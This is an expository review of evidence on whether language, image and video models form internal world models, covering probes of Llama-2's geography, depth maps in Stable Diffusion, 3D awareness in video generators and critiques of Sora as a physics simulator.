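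Researchers had extracted geography from text long before Llama-2. In *Language encodes geographical information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, a technique based on which words occur in similar texts. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Gurnee and Tegmark cite both papers but object that earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

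### What simple word vectors recover

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, answered this objection by running the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places. One baseline averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each name. A stronger one used a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it already distinguished places with the same name. The table covers the places that have both kinds of vector.

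| What the probe receives | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Activations of Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Activations of Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 |

Simple word associations therefore account for about half of the variation in coordinates. Some of these associations have little to do with geography. For example, the vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for the names of American universities.

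Barenholtz also calculated that placing every location at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2. A score of 0.9 for the whole world therefore does not show that a network represents anything finer than countries. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than always guessing the average location. This is evidence against a single set of coordinates that works everywhere, but not against more local maps.

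Barenholtz's results also show that Llama-2 holds some geographic detail beyond country labels and simple word associations. The original Llama-2 probe ordered places within countries poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when Barenholtz removed the country information from the activations and fitted a new probe, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the simple word vectors could explain lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. The article vectors match Pythia on R², as the abstract emphasises, but their typical error is twice Pythia's. They also start with the identity of each place, which a language model has to infer from the name.

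In their definition of world models, Li and colleagues argue that more work is needed before the Llama-2 map can be called "learned", because data on which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. This is true of the training text as a whole, but the network's input in this experiment was only a name. The letters of "Lima" do not give the city's latitude, so that information must have come from training. The comparison with word vectors shows that much simpler training also supplies a good part of it.

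### Marcus's critique and a reply

Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He noted that the map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic and that researchers had published similar findings in 2009 and 2017. He added that it doesn't take a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, pointed out that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, when the two ends should meet.

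Some of these faults may come from the probe rather than the network. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted longitude as an ordinary number. A regression with imperfect information also pulls its predictions towards the average location, which would move cities on the American east coast out to sea. The network might distinguish Boston from a point in the Atlantic even though the probe does not.

The more basic reply is that learning a model of geography from text would involve compressing statistics about places into coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a world model as a compact model of the process behind the data, which a network may learn by compressing the data. The 39,585 places in their world dataset form about 783 million pairs. If distance explained how often the two places in each pair appear together, 79,170 coordinates, two per place, could replace a table of all those frequencies.

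An experiment by Karkada and colleagues, on months instead of places, supports this reply. In word vectors, the months form a circle. The circle remained after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. The vectors therefore reflect the time of year, a hidden variable, and not just which months appear together.

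But a probe that turns activations into two coordinates does not show that the network has made this compression. Llama-2 represents each name with 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on model size, and the coordinates may be a by-product of other information in them. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Williams (2025) similarly argues that a match between activations and the world counts as representation only if the system uses the match to succeed at its task. A language model might instead be using a match between its activations and the statistics of text, which happen to resemble the world.

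### Do models use the coordinates?

Davis suggested taking a city that the map puts in the ocean, asking the model how far that city is from a correctly placed one, and seeing whether the answer reflects the wrong position. Davis bet that it would not. A negative result would be hard to interpret if the probe had caused the misplacement. A more informative test would be to change a city's coordinates in the activations and see whether the model's answers change to match.

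In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-Neo, a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to name the country of each city. They adjusted the city's activations so that a probe read its location either more accurately or less accurately. The adjustments that made the reading more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.0018, while those that made it less accurate reduced the share to nearly zero.

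Chen and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that the model uses the coordinates. But they made 80 successive changes to the activations, which may have damaged much more than location information, and they do not report the effect of random changes of the same size for this experiment. In a more specific test, they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as the claim predicts, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

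Later studies give stronger evidence that language models use spatial information, but for different kinds of space. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how described objects are arranged, and pushing the activations along a spatial direction produced the intended answer in all 100 tests of the relation "above". *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that replacing activations in the middle layers shifted answers in spatial tasks as predicted. But its probes reached an R² of at most about 0.4, and the spatial information was short-lived and mostly specific to one type of task.

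*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a linear map of Manhattan in a specialised network, with an R² of 0.988 compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network, but states that it does not show that the network uses these coordinates. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), researchers trained small transformers on problems generated from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, then fine-tuned them on 100 invented cities. Training on certain tasks kept the new cities from fitting into the existing map, whereas a city added once to a real map is available for every purpose.

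None of these experiments moved a place on the Llama-2 map and found that the model's answers about distances or directions changed to match. The coordinates can be decoded from Llama-2, but no one has yet shown that the model uses them to answer geographic questions.

### Brown University and the frozen drink

In April 2026, Brown University published an article headlined "Do AI language models 'understand' the real world? On a basic level, they do ...". MIT News had made a similar claim about a network trained on robot programs, but the Brown study used ordinary language models.

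The release qualifies the word "understanding" by putting it in quotation marks, describing the finding as "at least something like an understanding", and specifying that this consists of mathematical differences between kinds of event. Near the end, it drops the quotation marks and says that modern language models "can indeed develop an understanding of the real world".

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used sets of sentences that differ in a few words. For example, someone chills a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, or nonsense). The study tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 13 billion parameters.

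For each pair of categories, they recorded the activations *h* at the final full stop and averaged the differences:

*v* = average of [*h*(probable sentence) − *h*(impossible sentence)]

The method classifies a new pair of sentences by multiplying each sentence's activations by *v* and labelling the one with the higher result as probable. Since there are only two sentences to choose between, guessing would be right half the time. Brown University reports an accuracy of roughly 85% for the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events.

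Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence, and better than random directions. Results for smaller models were mixed. The release lists GPT-2 among the models tested but omits that every version of it has fewer than 2 billion parameters.

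Simple word associations cannot explain all of these results. One collection contrasts "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The laptop bought the teacher". Averaging the word vectors would give the same result for both sentences, but the larger models' activations reliably separated such pairs. In another collection, the nonsensical sentence sounds more familiar than the sensible one. For example, a microscope, rather than a traveler, funds scientific research. Sentence probabilities consistently gave the wrong answer for these pairs, but the activation vectors did not.

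The evidence for separating impossible events from nonsense is weaker. *Shades of Zero* (2025), the source of the drink sentences, found that people distinguish the two categories even though they rate both as almost equally unlikely. None of the three additional collections contains both categories, so Lepori and colleagues could test this distinction only on further sentences from the original set. The nonsense sentences in that set use abstract words in place of physical objects, such as a cake baked inside a sigh, so the vector may respond partly to abstract words. Consistent with this, its readings correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence and how much it made them think of objects and places.

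To make the comparison with people, Lepori and colleagues fitted a further statistical model, a logistic regression. It uses a sentence's position along three of the vectors to predict how people divide their answers. The table gives the regression's predictions for activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Someone is about to... | People answering "possible" | Prediction from the vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
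|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors clearly contain information about human judgements that sentence probability lacks. But Lepori said in the release that where people were evenly split, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well". The regression, not the language models, assigned those probabilities, after the researchers had fitted it to people's answers for other sentences.

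Lepori also told Brown University that the work gives some evidence that models encode "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The paper more cautiously presents the vectors as a possible way to find out "how and whether they have encoded the causal principles". A model could learn from text that fire does not go with chilling drinks, yet not represent what heat does to a liquid. The researchers propose testing for such a principle with controlled sentences that violate physics in different ways.

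A preliminary intervention added the vectors to the activations of two models while they completed 30 sentences. Normally, Gemma 2 continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". With the vector for impossible events it gave a song or a snake, and with the vector for inconceivable events (nonsense), a smile. Overall, the completions became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But some "impossible" completions were possible, such as measuring furniture with a laser, and the comparison was with no intervention rather than with a random vector of the same size. The vectors may have a causal role, but part of the effect could come from disturbing the activations in any way.

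## Depth found inside image models and the claim that they know three-dimensional space

Language models learn about places from text, while image generators learn from pictures, which contain far more clues to the layout of a scene. But a photograph of a street does not record the distance to each car. If an image generator represents distance anyway, it has learned to do so without distance labels.

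Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for such a representation in version 1 of Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a text prompt into a picture. This version was trained without explicit depth information. Viégas and Wattenberg had also worked on Othello-GPT, and this study uses the same method of fitting a probe and then using it to change the activations.

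### Reading depth from an unfinished picture

Stable Diffusion begins with random noise and removes it in steps (15 in this study), working on a compressed version of the picture. At each step, a denoising network estimates the remaining noise. After the last step, a second network, the autoencoder, expands the result into a visible picture.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and used two other networks to label them, because nobody can measure distances in scenes that don't exist. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER marked the main foreground object. The researchers removed explicit pictures, pictures with distorted objects (about 10%), pictures without depth, such as comic art, and pictures in which TRACER found no object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to fit the probes and 371 to test them.

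The depth scores measure agreement with MiDaS, not with true distances. Removing distorted pictures was reasonable because MiDaS can't label them reliably, but the generator's geometry was also most likely to be wrong in those pictures.

The depth probe was linear and used the same weights at every location in a layer. The researchers stretched its depth map to the picture's 512 by 512 pixels. In some layers the map has only 16 by 16 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A similar probe classified each location as foreground or background. The researchers scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled objects, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

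| Source of the activations | Foreground overlap, step 5 | Foreground overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoising network (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The depth errors have no physical unit, but training reduced the squared error by about three-quarters compared with the untrained network (1 − 0.47²/0.95² ≈ 0.76). The autoencoder received the same compressed picture, and a linear probe recovered little depth from its activations, even at the last step.

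The probe could outline the foreground object by the second step and the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, when a person looking at the picture would see mostly noise. MiDaS failed on the unfinished pictures until step 11. That comparison favors the generator, because MiDaS was trained on natural images, not noisy ones. A network that estimates the noise in a picture also implicitly estimates the finished picture, since subtracting the noise leaves the picture. A stricter comparison would run MiDaS on that estimate.

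### Moving an object by changing the activations

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the generator uses this information:

1. Take the outline of the foreground object in a generated picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels, both horizontally and vertically.
2. Generate the picture again from the same prompt and the same initial noise.
3. During the first five steps, adjust the activations until the probe reads the object at its new position.
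4. Let the generator finish without further changes, and compare the object in the new picture with the shifted outline.

Over 1,855 tests, the median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. The researchers also shifted whole depth maps, adjusting the activations during the first three steps, and the median error relative to the shifted map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. They did not test random changes of the same size, but a random change would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, so the results are good evidence that the model uses these internal representations to generate its images.

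But these changes moved things across the picture, not towards or away from the viewer. To move an object sideways, the generator only needs to represent where it is in the picture. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested the third dimension by adding a second object to the depth map and increasing its distance, and the object looked farther away in the resulting pictures. However, they had already shrunk the distant object in the depth map to obey the rules of perspective, so the experiment doesn't show that the generator would have applied those rules on its own. They prepared these examples by hand and report no statistics for them.

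The experiments support the claim that Stable Diffusion forms a rough map of what is near and far in a picture and uses it to generate that picture. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues describe "an internal linear representation related to scene geometry". They go further in their introduction, where they present the results as additional evidence that neural networks learn to create world models.

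In online debates, people have used findings like these to argue that a generator builds a three-dimensional scene from the prompt and then renders it, much as graphics software does. A depth map contains much less information than such a scene. It gives one distance for each visible point, and doesn't describe the far side of a chair or how the room would look from the door.

### Errors in shadows and perspective

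In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) cite this study among several that suggest image generators "understand" geometry (the quotation marks are theirs). They examined the finished pictures instead of the activations. They used captions of real photographs to generate hundreds of thousands of indoor and outdoor scenes with four generators, including a later version of Stable Diffusion. They then trained three classifiers to tell the generated pictures from real ones.

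One classifier received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the picture, and the third only a map of each pixel's orientation relative to the horizon and vanishing points. To rule out giveaways such as odd textures, the researchers also trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and collected the pictures on which it did no better than guessing.

Each classifier's score is its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the tests, the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On pictures where the pixel classifier couldn't tell real from generated, the line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the orientation classifier 0.84 for outdoor scenes. Classifiers trained on pictures from the generator Kandinsky also worked on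 pictures from DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

These scores show that real and generated pictures differ in their geometric features, but the differences may not be errors. Generated rooms might, for example, contain fewer lines or show the scene from more conventional angles. In a supplementary test, simple statistics of the features identified generated pictures better than chance, though less well than the classifiers. Other networks also had to extract the features from the pixels, so an odd texture could still have affected which lines they found.

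Sarkar and colleagues show examples of errors in generated images, such as two chairs in one room with shadows from different light sources. But their subtitle, "Generative Models don't know Projective Geometry...for now", overstates the models' failure. The experiments support the narrower claim that generators from around 2023 often failed to apply projective geometry accurately.

### Why rough depth does not give correct perspective

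A generator can have a rough depth map and still draw faulty perspective, because perspective demands far more precision. In a simple camera with focal length *f*, a point at horizontal position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* appears in the picture at

*x* = *fX*/*Z*, *y* = *fY*/*Z*.

Consider a straight edge that starts at (*X₀*, *Y₀*, *Z₀*) and runs in the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*), with *c* not zero. Its points are (*X₀* + *ta*, *Y₀* + *tb*, *Z₀* + *tc*), and as *t* grows, their position in the picture approaches

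(*fa*/*c*, *fb*/*c*).

The formula no longer contains the starting point, so all edges that run in the same direction, such as the two sides of a corridor, must point to a single vanishing point, however far apart they are in the picture.

Suppose one edge of a shelf is horizontal in the picture and another starts 200 pixels above it and slopes down at 11.3 degrees. The two lines meet 1,000 pixels away. If the generator draws the second edge at 9.3 degrees instead, they meet about 1,220 pixels away. If 200 pixels of that edge are visible, its far end is only about 7 pixels out of place, much less than the 32-pixel width of a cell in the coarser depth maps. A depth probe would hardly register the mistake, but a classifier that checks whether lines are consistent with each other could detect it.

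Shadows also require distant parts of a picture to agree, because each shadow has to fit the object, the ground and a light source shared with every other shadow. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that generators fail because this takes close coordination over long distances, and speculate that a solution will require new designs rather than just more data.

### The same point from another angle

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, compared two kinds of evidence for three-dimensional structure. For depth, they fitted nonlinear probes to photographs of rooms, using true distances recorded by a depth camera instead of relying on MiDaS. For agreement between views, they used no probe. They took two photographs of the same object from different angles and matched each point in one to the point in the other with the most similar activations.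 They then kept the 1,000 clearest matches for each pair and counted how many linked nearly the same point on the object.

The table compares Stable Diffusion with DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The first column gives the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The other columns give the share of correct matches between two views as the angle between them increases, using the layer of each network that performed best on average.

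| Network | Depth (rooms) | Matches, 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 69.3% | 45.9% | 32.0% |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6% | 91.2% | 58.9% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| CLIP | 52.1% | 42.3% | 26.2% | 16.2% | 10.7% |

El Banani and colleagues think CLIP estimates depth mainly from rough rules, such as assuming that floor pixels are close, so its 52.1% roughly indicates how well such rules can do. Stable Diffusion estimated depth far better and matched similar views as well as DINOv2 did, but when the views were furthest apart in angle, its matching was hardly better than CLIP's.

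When a chair was shown from a new angle, Stable Diffusion's activations still matched legs with legs, but often the wrong ones, as if they recorded "chair leg on the right of the picture" and not a particular leg. The researchers suspect a connection with the "Janus problem", in which three-dimensional animals made with image generators have several faces. They conclude that such models learn representations that are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". The Decoder's *Probe3D study examines how well AI models understand the third dimension* also reports that the study treats surface reconstruction and consistency across views as separate abilities.

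The matching test requires the activations for a point to be similar from both angles, so a network that represents each point together with the direction of view could fail even if a trained probe could work out the match. El Banani and colleagues mention view-specific representations as a possible explanation for poor matching. The paired photographs were also taken in different surroundings, so the background and lighting changed as well as the angle. Poor matching is therefore evidence against a single view-independent model of the object, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information to relate the views.

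*Feat2GS* (2024) argues that tests of depth and matching leave out texture and require three-dimensional measurements, which limits the scenes researchers can use. It instead converts a network's activations into a cloud of small colored blobs and measures how well the cloud reproduces the scene from new angles.

### What newer video generators add

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested whether a trained probe can relate several views. They ran real videos through video generators and recorded the activations. They then trained the probe, a small transformer, to use the activations for four frames to predict the depth of each pixel, the camera's movement, and the position of every visible point in one shared coordinate system.

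The table gives results for videos of large, cluttered scenes. DINOv2 processed each frame separately, so the probe alone had to relate the frames to one another. Fast3R was trained specifically to reconstruct three-dimensional points. CogVideoX and the newer WAN2.1-14B are video generators.

| Source of the activations | Depth error | Point error | Camera score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
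| DINOv2 | 0.534 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
| CogVideoX | 0.608 | 1.748 | 0.486 |
| Fast3R | 0.514 | 1.379 | 0.637 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.323 | 1.051 | 0.660 |

This is a clear advance on the 2023 findings, which concerned relative depth in a single picture. A probe can recover a shared layout and the camera's movement from WAN's activations, more accurately here than from those of Fast3R, a network trained for the purpose. Fast3R was slightly ahead on videos of single objects, which it had seen in training, with a point error of 0.262 against WAN's 0.284. The results also confirm that depth is a poor substitute for layout, since DINOv2 had a lower depth error than CogVideoX but a much higher point error.

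Huang and colleagues define three-dimensional awareness as how well a probe can recover the structure from the activations, so when their abstract describes these results as "strong 3D understanding", the claim is about decodable information. The probe is nonlinear and trained on three-dimensional data, and the correct answers come from another network, VGGT, which processed every frame of each video. The researchers included no untrained video generator as a control and did not change the activations to test whether the generators use this information.

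The input videos were also real, so their frames were bound to agree with one another. Extracting a consistent layout from such footage is a different task from generating consistent footage, and Huang and colleagues note that video generators fine-tuned on small amounts of three-dimensional data still produce inconsistent scenes. Whether generated motion obeys physics is a separate question. WAN's activations are useful in practice, however. When the researchers trained a version of VGGT on them, it reconstructed scenes and objects better than one based on DINO.

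### Information that a model has but does not use

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can be used to compare directly what a network encodes with what it uses. A typical one combines an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's activations into input for the language model.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, combined four image encoders with the same language model, Vicuna, and left the encoders unchanged so that they could test each one both alone and as part of the full model. In the matching task, for example, one point is marked in the first picture, and the second picture has four points labelled A to D, one of which is the same point. To test the encoder alone, they chose the labelled point whose activations were most similar to those of the marked point. The full model had to answer in words.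 The table gives the results for DINOv2.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Find the same point in another picture | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Find the picture of a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

The full model did worse than guessing on the matching task, although the correct answer was easy to obtain from its own encoder. Its answers to many questions followed a similar pattern with or without the picture, such as favoring the same letters. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in three widely used models, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL.

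The depth comparison favors the encoder, because the researchers trained a decoder to read depth from it but gave the full model no training on the task. Neither had training for the matching task, but the encoder test used the exact positions of the marked points, while the full model had to find the marks and letters itself.

To locate the failure, the researchers also read the answers from activations inside the connecting network and the language model for four of the study's six tasks, though not for depth. The information mostly survived until the last layer. Training a few extra prompt elements on 1,000 examples helped little.

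They then fine-tuned each of the three parts separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. In most tasks, adjusting the language model helped most, and it then attended more to the marked points. Part of the original failure may therefore have come from attending to the wrong places. Either way, the model had information that it was not using but could learn to use.

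A result for pictures in general suggests the same thing. Liu (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, reports that highlighting the parts of a picture that a model's deeper layers already attend to makes its answers more accurate without further training. The method worked for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

Other researchers are designing tests to find the source of wrong answers about space. Liu (2026) separates the use of depth cues in a picture from the language model's biases in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering*. Zhang (2026) found in *Anchored, Not Graded* that vision-language models fail to use changes in a surface's texture to judge how steeply it slants. Zhang interprets this as a failure to express the slant in words, not necessarily a failure to encode it. A low score on a spatial question-answering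 test could come from either failure.

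## Sora and the claim that video generators simulate the physical world

Public claims about video generators rest mostly on the videos they produce, whereas the experiments in the previous section measured what a probe can recover from their activations. OpenAI made the most influential claim on 15 February 2024, when it presented Sora, which could turn a text prompt into a video of up to a minute.

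### From a promising path to a physics engine

The title of OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*, states as fact what the text proposes as a goal. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that its results "suggest" that scaling up video generators is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". By the end of the discussion, it wrote that Sora's capabilities "demonstrate" this. It also described "emerging simulation capabilities" and called them "purely phenomena of scale", because it had not built any assumptions about objects or three dimensions into the model.

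OpenAI supported the claim with sample videos and reported no measurements of physical accuracy. In one video, a painter's brush strokes stay on the canvas, and in another, a man leaves bite marks in a burger. OpenAI acknowledged that eating does not always change the food correctly, that Sora does not accurately model glass shattering, and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere. Marcus, in *Sora's Surreal Physics*, warned that few people outside the company had tried Sora, so the public could judge it only from "cherry-picked videos".

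OpenAI also wrote that Sora can simulate video games. A prompt that mentions Minecraft produces footage of a player moving through the game, and OpenAI described Sora as controlling the player while rendering the world. But OpenAI did not report choosing the player's actions and checking what followed, so the footage is not evidence of a world model in the narrow sense.

Commentators repeated the claim without the hedge. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, called Sora a "data-driven physics engine". TechFinitive's *What is Sora?* quotes his comment on a sample video of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee: "the engine still implements the correct physical rules that we expect". An event page from the University of Southern California credited such generators with a "comprehensive General World Model" that lets them "accurately predict and simulate complex physical interactions". Two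 years later, the newsletter TheSequence (2026) was still calling video generators "the new physics engines".

The coffee cup is a poor example of correct physics. Gravity governs long waves on water, while surface tension governs short ones. The two effects are equally strong at a wavelength of

λ = 2π√(σ/ρ*g*) ≈ 1.7 cm,

where σ is the surface tension of water, ρ its density and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Ships that fit in a cup are a few centimetres long, so most of the waves around them would be shorter than this and would look like smooth ripples, not a stormy sea in miniature. The video also contains a plainer mistake. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, from the newsletter The Batch, points out that the rim of the cup leaves the frame as the camera moves and later emerges from the waves.

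### How Sora makes a video

Sora is a diffusion transformer, which combines the noise-removal method of Stable Diffusion with the type of network used in language models. Its training works as follows:

1. A compression network turns a video into a smaller array of numbers, reducing it in both space and time.
2. The system cuts this array into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time.
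3. It adds random noise to the patches.
4. The transformer receives the noisy patches and a text description, and predicts the clean patches.

In one common form, with clean patches *x*, random noise ε and a noise level *s* between 0 and 1, training minimises the average of

‖*f*((1 − *s*)*x* + *s*ε, *s*, text) − *x*‖²,

where *f* is the transformer. To make a new video, the system removes noise from all the patches together, much as Stable Diffusion does for a single picture.

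Sora generates the whole video at once. A computer game's physics engine calculates one moment and then the next, but Sora has no such order built in. OpenAI used Sora to extend a clip backwards in time, producing several different beginnings that led to the same ending.

This training only reduces a real network's average error, so it may not force the network to learn physics. Some people argue that it does, because the best possible prediction of the clean patches uses every regularity in the data, including gravity. But physics often affects few pixels. If a ball covers 0.5% of the picture and the network puts it in the wrong place, the only wrong pixels are those where the ball is and those where it should be, which make up at most 1% of the picture. A slightly wrong texture on the wall behind the ball could add more to the error.

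Training a video generator to remove noise does not rule out an internal simulation. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, yet it formed a model of the board and used it. A video generator could likewise represent the speed of a ball because that helps it remove the noise. Researchers are starting to look inside these networks to find out whether they do this. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), for example, studies where video diffusion models hold physical quantities.

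### What "simulation" would mean

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, give a precise definition of a physically coherent video. Let *z_t* be the state at frame *t*, such as the positions and speeds of all objects. A video with frames *I_t* is coherent if there is a series of states for which

*z_{t+1}* = *z_t* + δ*F*(*z_t*) and *I_t* = *R*(*z_t*),

where δ is the time between frames, *F* is the physical law and *R* is the rule that turns a state into a picture. This is a requirement on the video, not on the system that made it. A generator could meet it without ever computing *z*, so "Sora simulates the world" can mean that its videos behave as if they came from a simulation, or that the network runs one internally.

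Marcus rejected both readings. After the investor David Friedberg said on a podcast that Sora had "learned physics, on its own", Marcus wrote *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*. He called Sora at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, which is different from how it works. Sora's videos showed levitating chairs, a basketball that passed through the rim and exploded, and people who vanished. These errors refute Fan's statement that the engine implements the correct rules.

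Marcus went further and concluded that "No actual physics is ever modeled" and that Sora "knows only about pixels and image spaces, not objects". Sora's errors do not establish this, because a poor internal model would also produce errors. Game engines compute the states of objects, yet they can let a fast ball pass through a thin wall if their time steps are too long. Marcus also wrote that Sora "absolutely fails" at object permanence, whereas OpenAI wrote that Sora often keeps track of hidden objects, but neither counted how often it succeeded.

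Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to the research strategy. Landymore reports in *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist* that LeCun saw nothing wrong with generating pixels to make videos, but considered it a "losing proposition" as a way to understand how the world works, because a generator has to fill in countless details that don't matter and can't be predicted. According to The Decoder, LeCun said the approach works for text because text has a finite number of symbols, but doesn't work for continuous sensory data. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Sora, which generates compressed patches instead of pixels, although the patches must hold enough detail to rebuild the picture. LeCun also had a rival system to promote, V-JEPA, which Meta had unveiled the same week.

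LeCun made a stronger argument in a post quoted on the blog of VIVE, a headset maker. He argued that there are very many plausible videos, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed". Suppose someone drops a cup, which may break or bounce depending on its material. A generator that always showed the cup breaking would produce a plausible video every time but could not predict which cups survive. A test of physics therefore has to fix the starting conditions and compare the generated video with what really happens.

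When OpenAI later released Sora to the public, Marcus noted that reviewers were still finding the same kinds of errors, and repeated an earlier prediction that more data would not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues tested a version of that prediction.

### Simple motion inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos, so they knew exactly what data the networks had learned from. The design followed Sora's, but the networks were small, with 22.5 million to 456 million parameters. They also received opening frames instead of a text prompt. In the simplest videos, a ball moves sideways at a constant speed. In others, two balls collide without losing energy, or a thrown ball falls under gravity.

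The network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in the generated frames, and the researchers averaged the difference between the generated and true velocities. The table gives the errors for constant motion.

| Network and training data | Speeds and sizes tested | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the program applied to true videos) | – | 0.010 |
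| 22.5 million parameters, 30,000 videos | Within the training range | 0.022 |
| 310 million parameters, 3 million videos | Within the training range | 0.012 |
| 310 million parameters, 3 million videos | Outside the training range | 0.427 |

Within the training range, the largest network in the table was almost as accurate as the measurement allows. Outside it, the error was about 35 times larger, although the network only had to move the ball the same distance in every frame. More data did not reliably help. For a network with 89.5 million parameters, the error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The largest network, with 456 million parameters, was no better there.

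The failure depends on where the untrained cases lie relative to the training data. Kang and colleagues trained networks on videos of slow and fast balls but left out medium speeds. When the gap was wide, a ball that started at a medium speed drifted towards one of the training speeds. When they narrowed the gap, or added a few medium speeds without increasing the number of videos, the network handled most of the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, it did well on new pairs of speeds that were surrounded by training pairs, and badly on pairs outside the training range.

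These networks could estimate what happens between their training examples, so they had learned more than a list of them. But they had not learned the law of inertia, which holds at every speed.

### New combinations of familiar objects

People constantly meet familiar objects in new arrangements, but rarely have to predict motion at speeds they have never encountered. Kang and colleagues tested whether networks could handle new combinations of familiar objects using PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination.

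The objects were hard to track automatically, so people judged whether each generated video looked physically abnormal. The researchers also compared it with the true video using a measure called PSNR,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*m*² / mean squared error),

where *m* is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

| Combinations in training | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations | PSNR, familiar | PSNR, new |
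|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| 30 | 3% | 18% | 32.7 | 27.1 |
| 60 | 2% | 10% | 32.4 | 27.3 |

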